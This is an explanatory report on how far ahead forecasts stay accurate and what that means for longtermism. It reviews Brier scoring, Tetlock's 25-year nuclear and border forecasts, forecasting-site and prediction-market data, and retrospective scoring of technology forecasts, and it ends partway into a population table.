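# How far ahead effects can be predicted, and whether the distant results of our actions are knowable

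## What it means to predict the distant future

Someone who spends money today to improve the world centuries from now needs grounds for thinking that the future will go better if they spend the money than if they keep it. They don't need to know what the year 2400 will look like. Whether anyone can have such grounds depends partly on evidence, since researchers have measured how far ahead people forecast well, and partly on philosophy. The answer bears most directly on the ethical view called longtermism.

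In this report, longtermism is the view that effects on the far future mainly determine what we ought to do. Greaves and Tarsney use the word for this stronger claim in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. In *'Longtermism'*, William MacAskill (2019) uses it for the weaker claim that improving the long-term future is one key moral priority among others, and uses "strong longtermism" for the claim that it is the key priority.

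In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) define the far future as everything after some surprisingly distant date, say 100 years from now. Their thesis is that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They judge options *ex ante*, on the information people have when they decide, and mostly by expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

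This makes the donor's task easier, since they have to foresee only how the money shifts the probabilities. The case for longtermism then rests on a multiplication. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so this chance alone contributes 10^14 (a hundred trillion) expected future people. An action that raises the probability of their existing by one in two million is then worth 50 million lives.

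The product is large mainly because the first number is enormous, but it is only as reliable as the second. If nobody can tell whether an action raises or lowers the probability, the product can't be calculated. Greaves and her co-authors themselves raise the objection that the world is too complex for us to foresee what our actions will do decades from now, let alone centuries. They concede that this is true of many actions but deny that it is true of all of them.

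### How to score a forecast

The *forecast horizon* is the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. Long horizons make research on forecasting slow. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues had to wait until 2022 to finish scoring forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the probability of nuclear war within 100 years. Unless such a war happens first, nobody can score that forecast until 2097. Even that forecast reaches only the start of what Greaves and MacAskill call the far future, which begins a hundred years out.

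A single outcome can't show whether a 70% forecast was right or wrong, so researchers judge many forecasts together. One measure is *calibration*, or how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. But well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Someone who forecasts a city's average chance of rain for every day of the year will be well calibrated, but the forecasts won't show which days are more likely to be rainy.

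The *Brier score* also takes in how well a forecaster separates the days when it rains from the days when it doesn't. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (The score's inventor, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his own figures run from 0 to 2 and are double these.)

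The squaring has a purpose. If an event's true chance is p and a forecaster says f, the average score works out as

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't control the last term, and the other is zero only when the forecast f equals the probability p. Forecasters therefore expect the best (lowest) score when they report the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 90% likely expects to score 0.09 by saying so, 0.10 by saying 100% and 0.25 by saying 50%.

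Whether 0.09 is a good score depends on how hard the questions were, so researchers compare forecasts with a *baseline*, a simple rule such as "no change" or the past frequency that a forecast must beat to show knowledge. *Skill* is how much more accurate the forecast is than the baseline, usually expressed as a proportion of the baseline's error. Brier's paper gives an example of ten rain forecasts for a period when it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's doubled scale, while repeating "30%" all ten times would have scored 0.42. The skill is 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55, which means the forecaster's error was a little over half smaller than the baseline's.

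Slides on forecast verification from NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, warn against comparing raw Brier scores across different sets of events. The p(1 − p) term is largest for events that happen half the time and tiny for rare ones, so a score of 0.05 on coups may show less knowledge than 0.20 on close elections.

### Why "no change" is hard to beat

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes an experiment in forecasting tornadoes that J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published in 1884. Finley made 2,803 forecasts for districts of the central and eastern United States, and 96.6% of them were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a person who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time, because tornadoes struck on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions.

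Finley still had some ability to tell when tornadoes were likely. They came on 28 of the 100 occasions when he forecast them and on 23 of the other 2,703. Read as certainties, his forecasts have a Brier score of 0.034, worse than the 0.018 for always forecasting "no tornado". If he had instead stated a 28% chance where he expected tornadoes and 0.9% elsewhere, his score would have been 0.015, which beats that baseline. This overstates how well he could have done, because he could have learned those frequencies only afterwards. But it shows that a yes-or-no forecast of a rare event can lose information that a probability would have kept.

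Gilbert's point applies to any rare event. Someone who always forecasts 0% gets a Brier score, where lower is better, equal to the event's frequency. If the event happens 2% of the time, that score is 0.02, which leaves very little room for improvement. Tetlock and his co-authors' nuclear questions showed this over the first five years, when only one of the 42 events they asked about had happened. Always predicting "no change" scored 0.02, while the forecasters averaged 0.03 and only the proliferation specialists matched the baseline. This was partly because forecasters could not choose a probability between 0% and 10%. After 25 years, five of the 42 events had happened, and the baseline scored 0.12 while the forecasters scored 0.07. The forecasters had become less accurate in absolute terms but more skilful relative to the baseline, because its score had worsened more than theirs.

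The catastrophes that longtermists worry about are the extreme case. A forecast of "no change" has always been right about human extinction, but nobody would be left to record it being wrong. The Brier score also works poorly for such events. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who said 0% scores 1.00 and one who said 1% scores 0.98, a small gap for a difference that might have mattered a great deal beforehand. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend a logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The 1% forecaster then scores 4.6 and the 0% forecaster receives an infinite penalty. Even with a better scoring rule, there are no past human extinctions to score forecasts against, so any evidence that people can put sensible probabilities on extinction has to come from their record on more ordinary questions.

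### The predictability horizon

The *predictability horizon* is the forecast horizon at which skill on a given question falls to zero, or to some stated low level. Meteorologists have developed this idea furthest. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) compared forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with climatology, the record of what the weather has usually been. The Centre runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions to get a spread of possible weather. For the weather at one place and one moment, this spread was more accurate than climatology until 16 to 23 days ahead. For averages over larger areas or longer periods, it stayed more accurate for considerably longer.

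Weather has such a limit because of sensitive dependence, the growth of tiny initial differences into large ones. But the number of days also depends on the forecasters. Buizza and Leutbecher report that over about ten years the Centre's useful forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a large Atlantic pressure pattern, went from nine days ahead to thirteen, although the atmosphere had not become any simpler. A predictability horizon therefore depends on the question, the baseline and the forecaster, and a phrase like "the future is unpredictable beyond ten years" has no definite meaning until someone specifies all three.

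An eclipse, an election and a population total show how far apart the horizons can lie.

Espenak and Meeus (2006), in *Five Millennium Canon of Solar Eclipses*, list 11,898 solar eclipses between 2000 BCE and 3000 CE. Astronomers can compute the dates because they can describe the orbits accurately. Where the Moon's shadow will fall is harder to predict because it also depends on how far the Earth has turned, and the Earth's rotation is slowing irregularly. According to Espenak, in *Accuracy of Eclipse Predictions*, current knowledge does not allow anyone to predict the irregularities. EclipseWise, a website that reproduces the catalogue's error estimates, gives a standard error for the year 3000 of 1,885 seconds, or 7.9 degrees of longitude, which is close to 900 kilometres at the equator. Astronomers can therefore predict the day of an eclipse a thousand years from now, but not which cities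 will go dark.

The horizon is far shorter for an election. Tetlock and his co-authors call it far-fetched that anyone could name the president of the United States 25 years ahead. Yet nearly everyone could correctly predict whether the country will hold a presidential election that year. Their skill would be zero, because they would only be repeating the baseline forecast of "no change". Zero skill can mean that something is unforeseeable or that the baseline is already very good, and arguments about long-range prediction go wrong when people confuse the two.

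Population is somewhere in between. Most of the adults of 2045 are already alive, so we can predict that year's total within fairly narrow bounds. Greaves and MacAskill cite a 2019 United Nations projection in which world population levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. After that the constraints weaken quickly. They mention a conjecture that the total will then shrink indefinitely, and their own long-run scenarios range from 10^10 lives per century on Earth to 10^34 in a galaxy of digital minds. We therefore can't estimate the population in the year 3000 to within twenty orders of magnitude, though we know the dates of that year's eclipses.

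### Four questions about the far future

People who disagree about whether the far future is knowable are often answering different questions:

1. What will the world be like? An answer is a *state forecast*.
2. What difference will an action make, compared with not taking it? An answer is an *impact forecast*.
3. How long will that difference last? This is the action's *persistence*.
4. Is the action's total effect good or bad? This is its *sign*.

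The sections below take these questions in this order. Answering one does not answer the others. The eclipse catalogue is a very accurate state forecast, but it covers events that no action will change. A doctor may know that a drug halves the risk of a stroke without knowing whether a particular patient will have one, which is an impact forecast without a state forecast.

Asteroid detection is one of the simplest cases, and Greaves and MacAskill put a figure or an assumption on each question. For the state of the world, they take a 1 in 150 million chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hits the Earth in the next hundred years, and a 1% chance that such an impact would end humanity. For the difference an action makes, they assume that finding the asteroid in advance would cut that extinction risk by a twentieth, and that finding all the remaining ones would cost at most $1.2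 billion. On these figures, spending $100 on detection would reduce the probability of extinction by about 3 × 10^−19.

Extinction is permanent, so the value of avoiding it depends on how many people would otherwise have lived. On the paper's main estimate of 10^24 expected future people, $100 spent on asteroid detection saves 300,000 lives. With 10^18 it saves 0.3 of a life, and with 10^14 it saves 0.00003. The paper's benchmark for doing good in the near future is distributing malaria bednets, which saves 0.025 lives per $100. Changing only the expected number of future people takes asteroid detection from about ten million times as effective as bednets to about 1/800 as effective.

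The remaining question is whether the effect is good or bad. The calculation assumes that future lives will be good on average, but Greaves and colleagues acknowledge that someone who expects them to be bad overall could regard extinction as the lesser evil. The calculation also leaves out the money's other effects, and some philosophers argue that for most actions such side effects leave us clueless, unable to tell whether the total effect is good or bad.

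## How fast the accuracy of probability forecasts falls with time

The most direct way to learn how far ahead people can predict is to ask them for probabilities, wait, and compare their scores at different forecast horizons. The psychologist Philip Tetlock started doing this in the 1980s. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, a conference interview, he recalled that American liberals and conservatives were then arguing about where the Soviet Union was heading. Neither side expected reforms as radical as Gorbachev's, but both had an explanation afterwards. Tetlock wanted a record of what experts had said beforehand. He began with specialists on the Soviet Union, gradually ran larger forecasting tournaments, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

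His questions had a fixed set of possible answers. One type asked whether the majority party in a stable democracy's legislature would lose, keep or strengthen its majority two elections later. The horizons were mostly 1, 3, 5, 10 or 25 years, but by 2005 few forecasts beyond five years had come due. Among the forecasts he could score, events that experts were 85% sure of happened roughly 65% or 70% of the time. Experts who forecast in their own field struggled to do better than experts from other fields. On questions about changes of leader, changes of policy or the economy, they also had trouble beating a rule that projected past frequencies forward.

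### Did the experts do no better than chance?

An expert can forecast much better than random guessing and still do worse than a rule based on past frequencies. Many people confused these two baselines and took from the book that experts forecast no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. The chimpanzee stands for random guessing, so it would be right a third of the time on a question with three possible answers. Tetlock and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the project did not show that experts are no better than the chimpanzee.

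People also cite the project for the claim that foresight runs out after about five years. The claim comes from Tetlock himself, who wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015, with Dan Gardner) that in his research "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out". Luke Muehlhauser looked up the scores behind that remark for *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, and found a smaller gap between short-range and long-range accuracy than he had assumed. Tetlock had also pooled the forecasts into just two groups, "short-term" (one or two years) and "long-term" (mostly three to five years). Comparing two groups can show that accuracy falls with time, but not how far it eventually falls.

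Tetlock and his co-authors were more careful in 2023 than he had been in 2015. They reported that the accuracy of specialists and generalists alike fell the further ahead they forecast, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the type of question. They also wrote that the project did not show that forecasting beyond three or five years is futile, because it "presented no data bearing directly on that controversy". In 2015 Tetlock had also written that there was no evidence of anyone forecasting politics or economics ten years out, except for the obvious and the odd lucky hit. That was a fair description of the evidence at the time, since hardly anyone had scored a ten-year forecast, but it was easy to mistake for evidence that nobody could make an accurate one.

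### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The best evidence on longer horizons comes from a side exercise in the same project, a set of forecasts about nuclear weapons that Tetlock and his co-authors finished scoring in 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists on nuclear weapons. Thirty-four took part in 1997, including eleven nuclear specialists and nine specialists on secession and border disputes. The 1997 group also estimated how likely various countries were to lose territory to secession or have their borders change.

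Tetlock and his co-authors chose the questions to give forecasters a fair chance. They wanted slow changes that happen in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years, and they left out countries like Iceland that nobody would suspect of building a bomb. Three countries on the nuclear list then declared themselves nuclear powers. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Both groups had judged Pakistan and North Korea, so those two countries count twice, making five events in 42 questions (12%). On the border list, nine of 40 questions (23%) ended in a change.

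The table gives the Brier scores. The "base rate" row shows the score for forecasting the event's actual frequency for every country. No forecaster could have known that frequency in advance, so this is a demanding baseline.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
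| "No change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Borders and secession** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| "No change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The nuclear specialists were clearly better than the other forecasters. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% from everyone else. When a specialist put the chance above 50%, the event failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. The specialists had no advantage on borders.

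The Brier score can be split into parts that show where the advantage came from:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution.

*Calibration error* is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. *Uncertainty* is the p(1 − p) term, where p is the events' overall frequency, so it depends only on the questions. *Resolution* is how well the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones. Over all three horizons, the nuclear specialists' score was 0.002 + 0.078 − 0.046 = 0.034. Everyone else had almost the same calibration error (0.003) but only half the resolution (0.023). So the specialists did better because they knew which countries to worry about, not because they were better at judging probabilities in general.

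Error grew by about 0.002 a year on the nuclear questions and about 0.005 a year on the border questions. The second rate is only roughly 2.5 times the first, because both are small rounded numbers with standard errors of 0.001. The scores in the table show the same contrast. Between 5 and 25 years, the base-rate score worsened by 0.08 on both sets of questions, because more events had time to happen. The average forecaster's score worsened by 0.04 on the nuclear questions and by 0.09 on the border questions. The border forecasters' skill relative to the base rate therefore fell from about a third at 5 and 10 years to about an eighth at 25. The nuclear specialists still had a skill of about a half at 25 years.

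In both fields and at every horizon, the average of enough people's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecast and the base rate, and averaging helped most at 25 years. Tetlock and his co-authors also tried a more elaborate method, which starts from the base rate and estimates how much of the forecasters' disagreement comes from knowing different things. This method did best at 5 and 10 years, but simple averaging did slightly better at 25. The researchers suggest that over the shorter periods forecasters have different real information worth combining, while over 25 years most of their disagreement may be noise, which averaging cancels out.

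### How much of this was luck?

A forecaster can score well by luck when something that nearly happened didn't. Tetlock and his co-authors tried to measure this by rescoring the forecasts against histories that might have happened. For the nuclear list, the only alternative they found even moderately plausible was that Iran had built a bomb. Scoring Iran as a nuclear state from 2008 slightly increased the specialists' lead over the others, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. When weapons also spread to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, everyone scored much worse, but the specialists still led by 0.36 standard deviations. Letting Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan secede made little difference to the border results.

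In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, while the other forecasters put it at 13%. None was used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been used before 2007, the ranking would have reversed, with a Brier score of 0.85 for the specialists and 0.73 for the others. But one outcome can't settle which group had the better estimate. The paper points out that the true risk might have been 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance that no nuclear weapon was used in the 25 years from 1997.

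Tetlock and his co-authors call their samples small and their measures of expertise inadequate. They also concede that the predictability they found may come from asking easy questions in a calm period of history. Because forecasters could not answer between 0% and 10%, 65% of their answers were zero. Most forecasters finished the whole nuclear list in about an hour.

The small number of events seems to me the more serious problem. The nuclear specialists' lead depends on three countries. The significance test is based on 126 data points, but these are 42 questions at three horizons each, and Pakistan and North Korea each appear six times. India and Pakistan tested weapons within the same year, and Pakistan was reacting to India, so the data contain closer to two independent events than 126.

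The paper reports that the specialists still came out ahead on the hard cases alone, whether those were the three countries that declared nuclear weapons, those three and Iran, or a longer list that included Iraq, Syria and Libya. This addresses the objection that easy cases, such as Sweden and Brazil, made the specialists look good, though someone who doubts long-range forecasting can also say that they only did their job of following the news. One forecaster gave good reasons for their 1997 answers. They thought that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred most of them, that India and Pakistan were about to declare, and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. North Korea tested a bomb nine years later.

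I think this would be hard to explain by luck, but it supports a fairly narrow claim. Building a bomb takes years, requires equipment that other governments watch for, and follows from motives that persist for decades. Borders change through wars and political collapses, and forecasters who had written about them professionally could not predict these changes better than other educated people.

### What the Good Judgment Project adds

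Tetlock's later work covers much shorter periods but includes far more forecasts. From 2011 he helped run the Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteers in a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The questions were about current affairs, such as whether Greece would leave the euro, and most forecasts were made one to six months ahead. The project called its most accurate members "superforecasters".

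Muehlhauser's review reproduces a chart of accuracy by forecast horizon from one of the project's unpublished reports. The chart uses a statistic that runs from 0.5, for chance, to 1, which Muehlhauser explains roughly as how often forecasters were on the right side of 50%. Just before a question closed, nearly everyone was on the right side. About 375 days before, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance, while superforecasters did substantially better and were about as accurate as they were 125 days ahead.

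He thinks that if we extend the chart to longer horizons, the results are "at least compatible with" superforecasters losing accuracy fairly slowly. He rightly presents this as a weak claim. A curve that is flat between four months and a year might stay flat for ten years or drop sharply in the second year, and we can't tell which from the project's data because its longest questions ran for only 18 to 24 months.

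In the Good Judgment Project, ordinary volunteers did no better than chance at one year, yet in the 25-year study Tetlock's non-specialists beat the base rate at 25. His non-specialists were highly educated, which may explain some of the gap, but I suspect the questions matter more. In 1997 an informed person could see that Pakistan was more likely to test a nuclear bomb than Sweden, and this was still true 25 years later. Whether Greece will leave the euro this year depends on a few meetings that have not happened yet. If so, we should be careful about comparing accuracy across horizons when the questions differ too.

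### When forecasts seem to improve with distance

This problem is easiest to see on public forecasting websites, which have collected tens of thousands of predictions. Charles Dillon analysed two of them for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. On one, PredictionBook, anyone could write a question and anyone could record a probability. He had 47,548 predictions, of which 1,369 looked more than five years ahead. Here are their average Brier scores:

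| Horizon | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 0.162 |
| 1–3 years | 0.162 |
| 3–5 years | 0.149 |
| Over 5 years | 0.140 |

These forecasters appear to predict the distant future better than the near future. Dillon suggests this is probably Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. Any single question is harder to answer further in advance, but people write different questions for different horizons, and the long-range ones may be easier.

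Forecasts can seem to become more accurate at longer range only because the mix of questions changes. Suppose a website asks about close calls, like elections, and long shots, like a country leaving the United Nations. On close calls, its forecasters score 0.20 within a year and 0.25 beyond five years, where lower scores are better. On long shots, they score 0.03 and 0.06. They get worse with time on both. But if nine in ten of the short-range questions are close calls, the short-range average is 0.18, and if four in five of the long-range questions are long shots, the long-range average is 0.10.

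The PredictionBook data show a sign of fading accuracy that doesn't appear in the averages: at longer horizons, events happened less often than people expected. Dillon fitted a correction on half of the data and tested it on the other half. The correction turns a stated 50% into about 32% for forecasts more than five years ahead, and into about 45% for forecasts under a year. He suggests that people find it hard to give a low probability to something that sounds plausible when there is a lot of time for it to happen. He warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, because the corrected long-range forecasts were still not very well calibrated.

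On the other website, Metaculus, moderators check the questions and the site publishes a combined forecast from its users. Across Dillon's 798 questions from Metaculus, the scores got slightly worse with distance, from 0.151 within a year to 0.167 and then 0.169 for longer periods. So the trends on the two sites are opposite, and neither site has much data beyond a few years. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found only eight Metaculus questions with a forecast that could be scored from five years before the answer was known.

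Newer data come mostly from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) reports that the Brier score of market prices worsens steadily with the time left until payout, from 0.032 for contracts within 30 days of paying out to 0.107 for those more than 180 days away.

Market prices have an extra problem, because buying a contract ties up money until the event is decided. A trader who could earn interest elsewhere won't pay a full dollar for a contract that pays a dollar in two years, even if the event is certain, so the price will look like doubt about the event. In the paper, correcting for this improved the Brier score only modestly. In an experiment reported in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), a long horizon made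 prices less accurate by 0.72 percentage points, about a tenth of what theory predicted, and paying traders interest removed about 83% of that loss. Both results suggest that tied-up money explains only a small part of the fall from 0.032 to 0.107. The rest could be real uncertainty about the future or a different mix of questions, and we can't separate the two using the raw scores.

Language models show the same pattern over days and hours. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models' forecasts with market prices and found that both generally became more accurate as the outcome approached. Some models beat the market at longer horizons, but the market was more accurate close to the outcome because traders took in breaking news faster.

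One way to avoid the problem of changing questions is to ask the same people the same questions at every horizon, as Tetlock did in 1988 and 1997. His forecasters judged Pakistan at 5, 10 and 25 years, so the list of countries can't explain why their scores fell. More events have time to happen over a longer period, so the base rate still has to be recalculated for each horizon.

The other way is to measure skill on each set of questions separately, as *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) does, using how often the events happened as the baseline. This could change how we read Dillon's figures. If 20% of the events in PredictionBook's longest-range questions happened, always forecasting 20% would have scored 0.16, which is worse than the forecasters' 0.140. If only 15% happened, always forecasting 15% would have scored 0.13, which is better than the forecasters did.

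### Extending the curve past 25 years

Tetlock and his co-authors do extend their results beyond the data, to show what an optimist could say. They fit the curve

B(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β)),

where B is the Brier score, t is the horizon in years, and α and β are positive numbers that they choose to fit the data. B starts at 0, since forecasters know the present, and rises towards 1. On this curve, the nuclear specialists would still be beating 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, a hundred years out. The border forecasters would reach 0.25 just after 50 years.

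I don't think we can rely much on these numbers. The curve is fitted to only three horizons, and its shape beyond them depends on the formula. The baseline would be a better ceiling than 1, because a score of 1 means being completely certain and wrong every time, which any forecaster can avoid.

The predictability horizon also depends on the choice of baseline. Always saying 50% does badly on events that rarely happen, so beating it shows little. At 25 years, the border forecasters scored 0.15 against 0.17 for the base rate. If that gap kept closing, their horizon would come much sooner than 50 years. But that base rate was calculated with hindsight, and a rule that someone could have followed in 1997 might have done worse, which would make the horizon later.

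A decay curve shows how quickly forecasts on a particular kind of question lose their advantage over a stated baseline, but only as far out as those forecasts have been scored. Forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders have been scored up to 25 years out. This evidence doesn't show that the advantage disappears after some fixed time, or that it lasts for a century.

Trusting the long-range forecasts of people who did well at shorter range helps little when those forecasts are close to everyone else's. In 1997 Tetlock's nuclear specialists had the strongest claim to that trust, and they disagreed with the other forecasters about the chance of nuclear war over the next 10 years. But over 50 years their average estimate was 29% against the others' 30%, and over 100 years it was 40% against 42%. Even if we knew exactly how much better the specialists were, our estimate of the chance of a nuclear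 war by 2097 would hardly change.

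## How past forecasts of technology, population, energy and the economy turned out

Tetlock wrote his questions so that someone could score the answers decades later. Most long-range forecasters don't do this, but since the 1960s they have published many forecasts whose dates have now passed. These forecasts cover subjects that Tetlock's lists of countries left out, such as technology, population, energy and the climate, so they might show whether people can predict further ahead on some subjects than on others.

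In his 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser looked for studies that scored large, varied collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Most of the arguments he had seen about long-range forecasting were anecdotes, with optimists listing forecasts that now look prescient and pessimists listing ones that now look silly. The few scoring studies he found had so many flaws that he concluded it was hard to learn much from them.

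### What is wrong with old forecasts

Many past forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters predicted that a central data storage facility with wide access would be in use between 1971 and 1991. What we now call the internet has grown steadily since the late 1960s, so, as Muehlhauser points out, the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

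Some forecasts are precise but hard to check. Forecasters in 1980 expected 400 cities to have more than a million people by 2000. Researchers who tried to verify this found two sources with figures for other years but none for 2000, and also had to decide what counts as a city.

Forecasters rarely gave probabilities. A 1977 forecast put the average fuel efficiency of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon, but didn't say how likely the result was to fall in that range. We therefore can't tell whether the forecaster thought a result outside it was quite likely or nearly impossible. Without probabilities, we also can't calculate a Brier score or check calibration.

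The lack of a baseline is probably the most serious fault. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a study that Muehlhauser commissioned, checked a forecast that most of the world's people would still be Asian in 2000. The forecast was correct, but anyone who assumed that nothing would change would have predicted the same. A high success rate may only mean that the forecasters stuck to easy subjects.

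Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters had much reason to be accurate, since as far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies later checked the forecasts. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which Kahn's biographer called "the fundamental text" of futurology (quoted in Open Philanthropy, 2017). It listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Nobody properly scored the list until Albright (2002) asked a panel of technologists and futurists to rate it for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely.

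### Three collections with very different scores

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored technology forecasts from a project for the US Defense Department that covered about 300 of them. They counted a forecast as a success if its predicted year for an event was off by no more than 30% of the forecast horizon, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. According to a summary by Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, about 38% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

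Whether 14% is worse than guessing depends on what we mean by guessing. A 25-year forecast has a 15-year window, from 17.5 to 32.5 years ahead. If the event was equally likely to happen at any time in the next 50 years, it would fall within the window 30% of the time, or 15% of the time if the period was 100 years. If it might never happen, the figure would be lower. Unlike Tetlock's questions, a forecast that something will happen around 1995 has no fixed list of answers from which to calculate the odds of a correct guess. Muehlhauser found the random-guess baselines in both this study and Mullins's unconvincing.

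Mullins, who had worked on the 2013 study, applied the same 30% rule to 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. They included *The Year 2000*, the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth*, reports by NASA and the United Nations, and the first assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Her team extracted 769 forecasts and could check the outcomes of 435. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20 years. She concluded that forecasts were no more accurate over one time frame than another.

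Much of this result comes from the rule, which lets a 10-year forecast miss by 3 years and still succeed, while a 30-year forecast can miss by 9. If the same share of forecasts fell inside both windows, the typical error in years must have been roughly three times as large at 30 years as at 10.

In Mullins's comparison of methods, 16% of expert forecasts were correct, compared with 48% of forecasts that extended numerical trends. But almost all of the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation report, so we can't tell whether the fault lay with expert judgement or only with that report. Some of the report's statements are also hard to make sense of. For example, it predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. Muehlhauser, who paid for Mullins's study, advises against drawing any major conclusions from it.

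Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more encouraging result. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, rating only subjects they knew. On a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), the average rating was 0.76. Kott and Perconti call this "respectably high" and conclude that the long-term future of technology is not unknowable.

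### Why the scores disagree

The studies defined success differently. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast for 2020 as correct if someone in any technologically advanced country had a tested system, a commercial product or an experimental one in use by that year, even if it arrived early. If someone in 1996 had predicted a guided mortar round for 2020 and one had appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would have given the forecast full marks. Under the 30% rule, the forecast would fail because 2005 is outside the window of 2013 to 2027.

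Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology would exist by a certain date, while Fye and colleagues asked when it would arrive. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, since expert forecasts had the highest share of events that eventually happened, and that quantitative methods are best at predicting when. This helps anyone who only needs to know what is coming, though it is also easier to be right that something will happen eventually than to be right about the date.

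Kott and Perconti's choice of forecasts probably raised the score too. They excluded publications with few technical details and dropped statements that were too vague to assess. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "X may be available if research on Z succeeds" became "X will be available". Removing the caveats could have lowered the score, but it means the score doesn't measure what the forecasters believed. There is also no baseline to compare the score with. One statement was that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, though the V-22 Osprey, a military transport with tilting rotors, had already flown in 1989.

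The paper did not count technologies that appeared without anyone on its list predicting them, which it calls a more profound limitation. A forecaster could get every prediction right and still miss the most important invention. The paper considers a missed technology as serious as a false prediction, because a country could face an enemy with a weapon it had never prepared for.

Scores also depend on who does the judging. A futurist reports on his blog, Andy Hinesight, that he and his colleagues scored about 67% when they checked their own forecasts, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his. In Albright's paper, an outside panel gave Kahn and Wiener less than 50%. The forecasts differed too, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but people who mark their own work have a reason to be generous. Kott and Perconti's judges had not made the forecasts they rated, but they were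 all Army technologists judging the Army's own field.

Despite their differences, these studies all found that forecasts about computing and related technologies were more accurate than others. Albright's panel rated about 80% of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communications correct, but under 50% in every other field. Kott and Perconti's average accuracy score was 0.87 for sensing, command and cyber technologies and 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest. Albright thinks computing forecasts did better because computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, and forecasters only had to assume that this would continue. Kott and Perconti are less sure of the reason.

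### Population, energy, climate and the economy

Mullins's collection is the only one of the three that goes beyond technology. It gives these success rates under the 30% rule:

| Subject | Forecasts verified | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 135 | 41% |
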